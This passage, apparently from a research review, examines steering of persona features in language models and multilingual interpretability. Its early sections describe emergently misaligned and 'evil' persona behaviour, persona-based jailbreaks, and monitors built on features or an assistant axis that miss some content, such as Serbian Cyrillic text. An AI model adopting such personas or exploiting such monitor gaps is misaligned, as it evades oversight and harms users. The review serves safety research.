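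Features with large effects on the letters were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. These features must do something other than directly promote villainous words, which makes the letter test better evidence about conduct than a page of threats. However, the published results are mainly comparisons between layers and don't establish how much each named feature affects the choice. Arditi and Chen chose ten features per model for closer study, partly by their effect on the letters and partly by their labels, so some of the ten may not have a large effect.

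The ten Llama features are varied. One fires on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and turning it up makes the model plan a nuclear meltdown. Another fires on the opening quotation mark just before a discriminatory quote, which suggests that it helps prepare a particular kind of text. Removing all ten from one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers without making the text incoherent, but some misalignment remained. That experiment also used free text, so it can't separate conduct from wording as the letters can.

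### What else could change the letter

A feature could also raise the score simply by promoting "A", as Arditi and Chen point out. The obvious control is to ask every question twice, with the options swapped. But averaging the probabilities over both orders would not be enough. Suppose that the model gives the misaligned option a probability of 10% in either order, and that a feature raises the logit of "A" by 2 and does nothing else:

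| Letter of the misaligned option | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | +2 |
| B | 10% | 1.5% | −2 |
| Average | 10% | 23% | 0 |

The average probability more than doubles, even though the feature promotes misaligned answers no more than aligned ones, because a probability of 10% has much more room to rise than to fall. The log-odds, log(P(misaligned) / P(aligned)), don't have this problem, so the control should swap the options and average the change in log-odds.

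*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered choices between two tasks. The direction came from the default assistant's activations, but it controlled choices under six different persona prompts. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 5% at one end of the range of steering strengths to 95% at the other. The setup treats the letters A and B symmetrically, so a preference for one letter can't explain this. The same direction also seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian in free text, so it probably encodes something about what the current character favours rather than one particular character.

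Swapping the options would leave at least two other explanations of the letter test. Steering that confuses the model could push the probability of each letter towards 50%, which would look like a large effect if the misaligned option started at 1%. One of the ten Llama features fires on "opposites" in general, as well as on jailbreaks that ask for an "AntiGPT", so it might make the model choose the wrong answer to any question. Testing the steered model on harmless questions, such as the capital of France, would reveal both problems.

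The wording of the options could also affect the choice. "Keep the cash for myself" sounds selfish, and a feature might promote whichever option sounds more like a villain's line. To rule this out, both options would have to sound equally kind, with the harm depending on facts given earlier in the question. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) has the same problem with extraversion. Steering for this trait changed which five of ten statements a model chose to describe itself, but the statements describe the trait outright, for example "I don't talk a lot".

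Even with perfect controls, the letter a model picks on a multiple-choice question is a stated choice rather than an action. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to be extraverted did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse on measures closer to behaviour and writing style. A feature that changes which letter a model picks should therefore also be tested in tasks where the model acts, like the ones with removable safety checks.

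### Four open models and random features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiments on four open models, with free-text answers to eight questions. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it scored low for alignment and reasonably high for coherence. The fine-tuning column gives the range across models trained on harmful medical, legal and security data:

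| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate with one feature | Rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The 62% came from a feature that fires on attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Steering with this feature produces answers that present the model as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans in cynical language. The answers sometimes add that the plans are hypothetical, so at least some of them look like role-play.

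Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the misalignment. The comparison gives little evidence on whether the features encode character or characteristic wording, because the researchers had selected features with labels such as manipulation, jailbreaks and sarcasm.

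Steering fine-tuned models back towards normal raises the same question. In the Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. The polite wording may have led the model to give better answers, or the judge may have been more lenient with bad answers that sounded polite. Checking whether the advice was correct would distinguish the two.

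To see what the features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each feature activated on them. For some features, the top documents were about villains and domination. For others, the top documents covered many topics and shared only a tone of irony, mockery or cynicism. The second group seems to encode a manner of writing, even though some features in this group also cause misaligned answers.

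Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But in tests with documents for three of the features, training on human-written text did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did produce it, at rates of up to 10.4%. So making a persona feature somewhat more active doesn't seem to be enough to make the assistant behave like the persona.

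### Trait vectors and their judges

Persona vectors are directions derived from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) or hallucination (a tendency to make things up). Chen and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and they don't require an SAE. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that these directions can be used to steer the traits and to detect when fine-tuning has changed them.

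*Steering at the Source* reuses the prompts for four of these vectors and shows how researchers typically score them. It combines 20 new questions with five system prompts that ask for the trait and five neutral ones, which gives 200 answers per trait. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An answer that merely sounds evil can score high for evil. Hallucination is a better trait to test because a made-up fact is false regardless of the tone it is written in.

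Traits with a recognisable style of writing may be easier to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that character archetypes and cues for style or format reached the highest trait scores, at fairly low steering strengths.

*Persona Matters* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade the quality of short answers, which depends less on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering towards a trait changed the score by an average of 0.172 in the small model Qwen3-4B and 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. But in the small model, steering towards the opposite traits also lowered quality, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most harmful. Becoming more factual shouldn't make a character's answers worse, so much of the effect could be damage from steering.

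### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied the assistant itself as a character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer and calculated:

Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average for the fully played roles

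The result is close to the main direction in which the roles differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. But a bard and an assistant differ in vocabulary, sentence rhythm and layout as well as in identity, and an average over whole answers includes all of these differences. Requests for rougher, more ironic writing also moved the models away from the assistant end, although a user who wants ironic prose isn't asking for a different assistant. The axis therefore seems to partly reflect style.

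Steering affected both wording and character. Steered far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, which could be purely stylistic. With less steering, the models changed how they identified themselves. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, normally identified itself as a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

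Steering towards the assistant changed the substance of harmful answers, not just their tone. Persona-based jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and this steering made them much less successful. The model usually still answered, but harmlessly. When playing an eco-extremist, Llama suggested cyberattacks on businesses before steering and boycotts after it.

In a further experiment, the researchers intervened only when an activation was too far from the assistant end:

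h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed for h · v. If h · v is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to bring it up to 5. If h · v is already 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, applying this formula reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little effect on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

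The axis doesn't specify which character replaces the assistant. The roles of angel and demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers to later requests. A monitor that relied on this axis alone would flag both roles about equally. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

### Features of the assistant and of role-played characters

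Demir (2026) found a similar axis between assistant and role-play in the SAE features of Gemma 3 27B. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looked at individual features in a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and checked the main findings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compared the default assistant, four characters the model played in conversation, and characters in stories it wrote.

Turning up some features makes a character behave like the assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help or saying that it is a language model. In Gemma, these features were active on average in 83% of assistant samples, 51% of role-play samples and 2% of story samples. In Llama, the figures were 74%, 56% and 0.03%. Steering with the features for the assistant's traits and nature usually affected role-played characters but not story characters. A pirate in a conversation and a pirate in a story may use much the same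 words, so vocabulary alone explains this difference poorly. However, a conversation has a user to help, and some of the features may encode that situation more than an identity.

Another Gemma feature looks much more like style. It was active in 97.5% to 100% of samples for stories and for three of the four role-played characters, but in only 45% for the fourth, a teacher, whose style is closest to the assistant's. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model playing an elven archivist named Lyra no longer mentioned her velvet robe or used literary phrasing. It greeted the user in the assistant's usual cheerful manner but still said it was Lyra, the archivist.

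The same feature sometimes fired when the model kept its default persona, including in 16% of samples where the user expressed anger. It is therefore an unreliable sign that another character has replaced the assistant, since the model may only have started to write more vividly. These comparisons rely on a judge's descriptions of generated text, so they give better evidence about identity and style than about what the model would choose.

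## Translation and patching experiments in multilingual models

Translation helps to distinguish a feature that encodes anger from one that promotes anger words. When an angry scene is translated into Chinese, its meaning stays the same, but the tokens the model reads and has to write change. A direction that encoded anger could be useful in both languages, but one that only raised the logit of "angry" would be little use for writing Chinese.

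A feature that responds to angry scenes in every language could still stand for the English word "angry". A model trained mostly on English might convert its input into English words, work with those and translate the result. Much of the research on multilingual models tests whether this happens.

### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used three tasks to test whether Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters use English internally. English made up 89.7% of these models' training text, and Chinese only 0.13%. In the translation task, a prompt showed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model had to copy a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it had to fill in the word missing from a short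 description, such as the word for "flower" in a description of something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its translation directly. They applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt after every layer. The tuned lens would have been unsuitable because it tends to show the model's final answer.

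In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, while that of the Chinese word spiked only in the last five layers. "Flower" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The results for German, French and Russian were similar, even though the researchers had discarded words that start with the same token as their English translation.

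The result was less clear in the repetition task, where English still came first in most languages but the Chinese word rose as early as the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary affected this result. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. English may appear in the readout partly because the model has no single token for the word in the other language.

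### Two explanations of an English readout

The model may translate "fleur" into "flower" and then into Chinese, or it may represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English token than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a three-dimensional sketch, and how it works can also be shown with made-up numbers.

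Suppose that the first coordinate of a vector stands for language, the second for sweetness and the third for everything else. The unembedding column for the English word "sweet" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the one for the Chinese word is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The English column has more of the sweetness coordinate, perhaps because the model has seen far more English. These are the logits for two activations:

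| Activation | English "sweet" | Chinese word for "sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (0, 10, 17) | 8 | 6 |
| Late layer: (5, 10, 17) | 5 | 10 |

In the middle layer, the English word is about 7.4 times as probable as the Chinese one, even though the language coordinate is zero. Because the model never represented an English word, the late layers don't have to translate one. They only have to add 5 to the language coordinate to make the Chinese word more probable than the English one.

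The third coordinate affects neither logit, so the lens can't show it. To estimate how much of the real activations is hidden in this way, Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations line up with the unembedding columns, relative to how closely those columns line up with one another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this ratio stayed at about 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English in the readout. Much of what the middle layers contain therefore has little direct effect on the next token.

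Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English. The activations they measured line up poorly with the unembedding columns, which fits this view but doesn't rule out that the model works with English words. An activation that held the English word "flower" along with a lot of information about the rest of the prompt would also line up poorly with those columns.

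### Patching the language and the concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, changed the activations instead of only reading them. They gave Llama-2-7B two prompts at a time. One might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Each prompt ended with the quotation mark that opens the answer. The researchers copied the activation at that mark from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts:

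| Layer patched | What the second prompt then produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

A patch in layers 12 to 16 changed the language without changing the concept. By that depth, the model had apparently determined that the output language was Italian but hadn't yet moved the concept of a book to the final position. This intermediate stage was less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

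*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds a useful control for such experiments by patching in an activation from the same example in one condition and from a different example in the other. If an activation from a different example still switches the output language, the switch can't depend on the meaning of that example's sentence.

To change the concept without changing the language, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at about layer 15 or earlier, the model was very likely to answer with the Chinese word for "book". They counted every suitable synonym in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and excluded pairs of words that shared a starting token.

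The model can therefore combine a new concept with the old output language. But "book" might still have a different representation in each input language. For example, the model could store "Buch" as a German word and have a separate mechanism for translating German into Chinese.

### One concept averaged over five languages

Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. They collected activations for the same concept from prompts whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the average into the prompt that asked for a translation from French to Chinese. If each activation consists of a shared concept and a part specific to the language, then

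average = shared concept + (sum of the five language parts) / 5

Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared concept vector and a language-specific vector, with all vectors of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A single activation then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared concept. Averaging the activations from five languages shrinks the combined language-specific part to a length of about 0.45 and raises the similarity with the shared concept to 0.91. If there were no shared concept, the average would have a similarity of only 0.45 with each of the five language-specific vectors. It would represent each word poorly, and the translation would probably suffer.

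Patching in an average across languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than patching from a single language did. The same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. As a control, the researchers averaged over five German-to-Italian translation prompts with different example words. This gave no improvement, so the benefit doesn't come from averaging out the example words. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote on what an ambiguous word means. German "Schloss", for example, can mean a castle or a lock, but Spanish "castillo" means only a castle.

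Dumas and colleagues also patched the averaged activation into a prompt that asked for a definition. Llama-2-7B then wrote definitions that were about as close to BabelNet's as those it wrote without patching, or closer. Defining an ant takes words other than "ant", so the activation must do more than promote one translation.

The argument from averaging assumes that the five languages would interfere with one another if they shared nothing. Suppose instead that a model has a separate detector for each language, and that each raises the logit of the Chinese word in proportion to its input. Averaging would cut each signal to a fifth of its strength, but the five would add up to one full signal, so it would do no harm. Models also rescale activations before each block, which could make the sum even larger. Real models aren't this simple, but the result is better seen as evidence against separate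 representations than as proof that there are none.

The result also doesn't show that the shared representation is independent of English. If the model turned "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into the English word "book", the average would combine five copies of "book" and work just as well. The copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found may also have carried the English word "child" from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one.

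Dumas and colleagues mostly test simple words for things that can be drawn, such as "book" and "lemon", and they don't test anger. They acknowledge that the results might differ for more complex concepts and for words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Evidence for an English-centred representation

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the representation is closer to English than Dumas and colleagues suggest. They had four models continue 720 open-ended prompts, and checked for each word the model wrote whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens readout. Some of these matches mean nothing, because a Dutch word such as "water" has the same spelling in English. Mandarin largely avoids this problem, and the figures for it are:

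| Model | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the readout |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya, trained on 23 languages, had the lowest rate. English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs but, in Llama and Aya, rare for function words such as the French "du". Llama's readout also contained "growing" several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch "kweken", so the English word may reflect a plan for later in the sentence.

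The difference between nouns and function words might come partly from the lens. A model can represent that a noun is plural without making any token that means "plural" likely. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found SAE features, shared across many languages, for grammatical number and gender. A model could therefore share grammatical representations across languages even when the lens shows no English function words.

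Schut and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, which doesn't rely on the lens. They computed a steering vector for each of 72 topic words from sentences in one language, then applied it while the model wrote in another. A separate vector set the output language. They counted the steering as successful if the text included the target word and remained coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the representation were universal, vectors from every language should have worked equally well.

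The English vectors might work best because they contain less noise, not because the direction they measure is specific to English. The models have seen more English than any other language, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all languages share. The averaging experiment supports this explanation, since it suggests that some languages lead the model to the right concept more reliably than others.

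Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits a shared representation quite well. They asked for the capital of a country in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed the activations:

mixture = α × (Dutch activation) + (1 − α) × (English activation)

Changing α mainly changed the language of the answer, while accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages. One would expect this if both activations contained the same fact and differed mostly in a language component. The mixtures tended to produce English answers, but this bias doesn't show that the fact itself is in English.

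Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since a translation prompt has one correct next word, whereas an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways. They also point out that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when generating text.

### Models with other dominant languages

The semantic hub hypothesis combines the two sides of this dispute. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever the language, and that this shared space can be interpreted through the dominant language of the training data. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub connects what the brain learns through different senses.

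To test the first part, the researchers took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured

similarity of a sentence to its translation − average similarity to unrelated sentences

The difference was positive and largest in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, for Baichuan-2, whose training data are mostly Chinese, and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

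The readouts varied much more. On ordinary Chinese text from Wikipedia, Llama-3's readouts gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, English text produced Chinese readouts in the middle layers. BLOOM's readouts were in no clear language and consisted mostly of symbols without an obvious meaning. BLOOM still had similar activations for a sentence and its translation, so a model can represent two languages similarly even when its readouts show words from neither.

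Similar activations don't show how much of a sentence's meaning the languages share. A model that matched the words one by one would also score above the baseline. Wu and colleagues didn't control for this in the translation experiment, but they did in another experiment that compared English sentences with logical formulas. For the sentence "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they swapped the two names in the formula, which changed who sold the cake but kept every word. In most models, the sentence was still more similar to the correct formula than to the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

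Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3 as it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They steered it with the difference between its representations of "good" and "bad", using either the English words or their equivalents in the language of the text. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones. Schut and colleagues found a clearer advantage for English, perhaps because they looked for a particular word in the output, while Wu and colleagues rated the output's sentiment.

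An experiment with sums gives better evidence about what a direction named after an English word can contain. Wu and colleagues had models continue expressions such as "4=1+". At the plus sign, they added a direction, computed from English number words, that should turn "three" into "two". At the best strengths, the models wrote the smaller digit followed by "+1" in more than 90% of cases, for example "4=1+2+1". A direction that merely promoted the word "two" would not explain why the models wrote a digit and then completed the sum correctly.

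### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had similar structures and included some features that responded in many languages. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

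The researchers then changed one part of the problem at a time:

| Part changed | Features replaced | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" with "synonym", at the end of the prompt | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size with heat, at the word "small" | An opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Output language | One language's detection features with another's | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

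The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. If they had simply promoted English words, the answers would probably have been in English. Swapping the operation and the operand also tests more than patching a single noun does, because the model had to use the new operation or operand to compute a different answer.

Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal strength, well outside the range the model would produce by itself. Damage to the activations probably doesn't explain the result, though, since it wouldn't produce a suitable synonym in each language. The answer also changed at about four times the normal strength in all three languages, which suggests a common mechanism. The researchers chose the size and heat features because they had the most influence on the answer. Many other features at that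 position seemed to fire only on the words "small" and "hot", so the model appears to represent both the word and the property.

The graphs also suggest why an English word might appear in a readout. The multilingual features for "large" often promote the English tokens "large" and "big" more strongly than the corresponding tokens in other languages. To answer in Chinese, the model relies more on additional features that promote the Chinese word. The logit lens would therefore probably rank the English word first even if the feature encoded the same concept in every language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

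This agrees with the J-lens experiment described earlier, in which swapping the vectors for English words changed a Chinese answer. But the antonym experiments cover only one simple question, so they don't show how often Claude works this way.

### Tests that vary the training data

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested more directly whether sharing depends on English by training models on different mixtures of languages. It found shared representations even in models trained without English or without any dominant language. English therefore isn't necessary for sharing, though a model trained mostly on English, such as Llama-2, could still rely on it. The paper also changed the output language by altering a small set of frequently active features in the final layers. Lindsey and colleagues altered language features in the early layers,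 so the output language can apparently be changed at more than one stage.

Readouts can also mix languages even when the prompt is in one language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) played 948 clips to an audio model, with every clip and prompt in English. Among the top readouts that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. For one music clip, the word "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The paper's explanation is that the model holds one concept and the lens returns whichever token lies nearest, which seems more plausible than the model working in five languages at once.

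Some researchers doubt that models rely on a representation shared across languages. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, for every language tested. The paper concludes that models process each question internally in the language it was asked in. Accuracy is only indirect evidence for this, because a translation can lose details that a model needs to recall a fact, even if the model represents both versions in the same way. The result still suggests that a question and its English translation may lead a model to recall different knowledge, even when they mean nearly the same thing.

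## Whether features and their labels hold across languages and scripts

Someone building an anger monitor would probably choose a feature by its English label. The patching experiments suggest that models share some concepts across languages, but they don't show whether a feature with a given label fires on the same content in Serbian. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this on Google's Gemma-3-27B.

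### The same sentence in four written forms

Serbian is useful for such a test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences on news, instructional and travel topics from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian ones and 29% of the Serbian ones.

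The model read each text, and Karne recorded which features of a 16,384-feature SAE were active at the last token. At layer 31, there were about 22 of them per text. To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard overlap of their sets of active features:

overlap = number of features active on both texts / number active on at least one

Suppose an English sentence about catching a disease abroad activates features for disease, travel, warnings, the end of a sentence and English. Its Russian translation activates the first four and a feature for Russian. The two sentences share four features out of six between them, an overlap of 0.67. An unrelated Russian sentence activates features for sport, rules, victory, the end of a sentence and Russian. It shares one feature with the English sentence out of nine between them, an overlap of 0.11.

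These are the mean overlaps across all layers of Gemma-3-27B. The last column converts each one into a number of shared features, assuming that both texts activate 22:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 (0.66 in the preprint's first version) | 17 |
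| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Meaning as well | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script changes almost every token the model reads, yet most active features stay the same. Texts that share only their meaning have three times as much feature overlap as unrelated texts. This overlap peaks at 0.57 somewhat before the middle of the network and falls towards the output. A feature that detects the English word "flood" can't contribute to it, because the word doesn't occur in the Russian text.

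The English and Russian texts share a little besides their meaning. Numbers such as "34" are written the same way in both, and an unrelated sentence usually lacks them. The unrelated sentence also tends to differ in topic, so the overlap may come from features for general topics, such as travel or disease, rather than features for what the sentence claims. A stricter control would keep the topic and the words but change the claim, as Wu and colleagues did when they swapped the buyer and the seller of a cake.

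Karne found the same general pattern in Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B, although the overlaps in Llama were lower (0.48 for script). The results depend more on the choice of the last token than on the choice of model. When Karne took each feature's maximum over the whole sentence instead, the overlap was close to 1 for every comparison. When Karne averaged over the sentence, the overlap varied erratically from layer to layer.

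### Labels tested in Serbian

For the second part of the study, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which suggests that they follow its content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, and a language model discarded the third of them that didn't describe content, such as those about spelling or formatting. Karne then checked whether each feature also fired on the other versions of the sentence. If it didn't, that counted as a miss. These are the miss rates in percent, using labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

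| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as an English paraphrase, and they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin letters. At layer 16, they missed the two scripts about equally often. The smaller Gemma models showed the same trend with depth. In a late layer of the one-billion-parameter model, features missed 54% of the Serbian sentences and 6% of the English paraphrases.

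A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian with Latin letters. It does not fire on the sentence in Serbian with Cyrillic letters, and its label does not include this exception.

Karne suspects the cause is how much of each form the model saw in training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. The miss rates follow this order, but with only four written forms, many other differences between them could produce the same order.

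One such difference is the number of tokens per word. Serbian takes 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin letters, compared with 1.2 for English. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian versions of a sentence. Token count is therefore unlikely to explain the overlap results, but the comparison doesn't test whether the model has learned the individual Cyrillic tokens less well.

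### What a miss means

The fourfold gap depends partly on how Karne chose the features. Each one had fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so the English paraphrase and the Russian original differed only in wording from a text that had activated it. The Serbian texts didn't have this advantage. If Karne had selected features with Serbian and Russian, the miss rate for English would probably have been higher. Karne calls the selection conservative because features that failed to carry over from English to Russian were excluded from the test. This is true of the Serbian miss rates by themselves, but it doesn't make the comparison with English fair. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, since one of the selection texts was in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic.

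A feature can also fire in a sentence that was counted as a miss, because Karne checked only the last token. For example, a feature labelled "mice" could fire on the Serbian word for mice in the middle of a sentence. A monitor that checks every token would catch that sentence.

These are JumpReLU SAEs, so each feature has a threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold. If such a feature responded 41% more weakly in Serbian, it would fall just below the threshold and count as a miss, even though most of the response remained. Karne adds that a more general feature may fire in place of the missing one, in which case the model would still represent the content in some form.

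Some misses reflect a problem with the label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's top passages, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands are unclear, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The sentence isn't about emergency preparedness, so judging by the label, the feature shouldn't fire on any of the four.

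The miss rates therefore measure how consistently a feature fires on different versions of the same sentence, not how often a feature for disease fails to fire when a sentence mentions disease. To estimate that, someone would have to check which sentences contain the labelled concept and count misses only in those. Karne was also the only person who judged the 60 cases, and could see which layer and script each one came from.

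### Romanized text and features for a language

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Karne's result on script. They converted Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters by machine, and found that the original and romanized text had mostly different "language-associated" features. The Jaccard overlap was typically below 0.3, compared with Karne's 0.73 for Serbian. Overlap with the features for English was close to zero, so the models weren't processing romanized Hindi as English either.

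The two studies measure different things. Karne compared all the features that were active on a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues compared only features that are selective for a language. They used a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which starts from the share of tokens in each language on which a feature is active:

q_k = share of active tokens in language k / sum of these shares over all languages

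entropy = −Σ q_k log q_k

The method selects features with low entropy across languages. A feature active on 40% of Hindi tokens and never in another language has q = 1 for Hindi and an entropy of 0. A feature active on 5% of the tokens in each of 11 languages has an entropy of log 11, or about 2.4, so the method would exclude a disease feature that works equally well in every language. An SAE feature must also be active in at least 98% of the sentences in some language and on at least 10% of the tokens. No feature for anger or disease would meet this requirement on ordinary text. The remaining features mark a text as Hindi or Chinese, and many of these probably depend on the script.

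A test by Verma and colleagues supports this view. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, the features selected for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, often overlapped with the original ones by more than 0.7. Features that tracked grammar should have changed more. The overlap was lower for several languages written in Latin letters, perhaps because a model needs more context to distinguish French from Spanish than to identify Thai.

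The romanized text is also less natural than Serbian in Latin letters. Serbian speakers use both alphabets, so a model's training data will include the same words in both, and the model can learn to connect them. People write Hindi in Latin letters online, but they spell it differently from a transliteration program. The Hindi word for "I" becomes "maiṁ" in a standard transliteration and "maim" if the accent mark is removed, while most people type "main". Even removing such marks changed most of the selected features. A model may well have learned to link two common spellings of a word without learning to link a common spelling to a very rare one.

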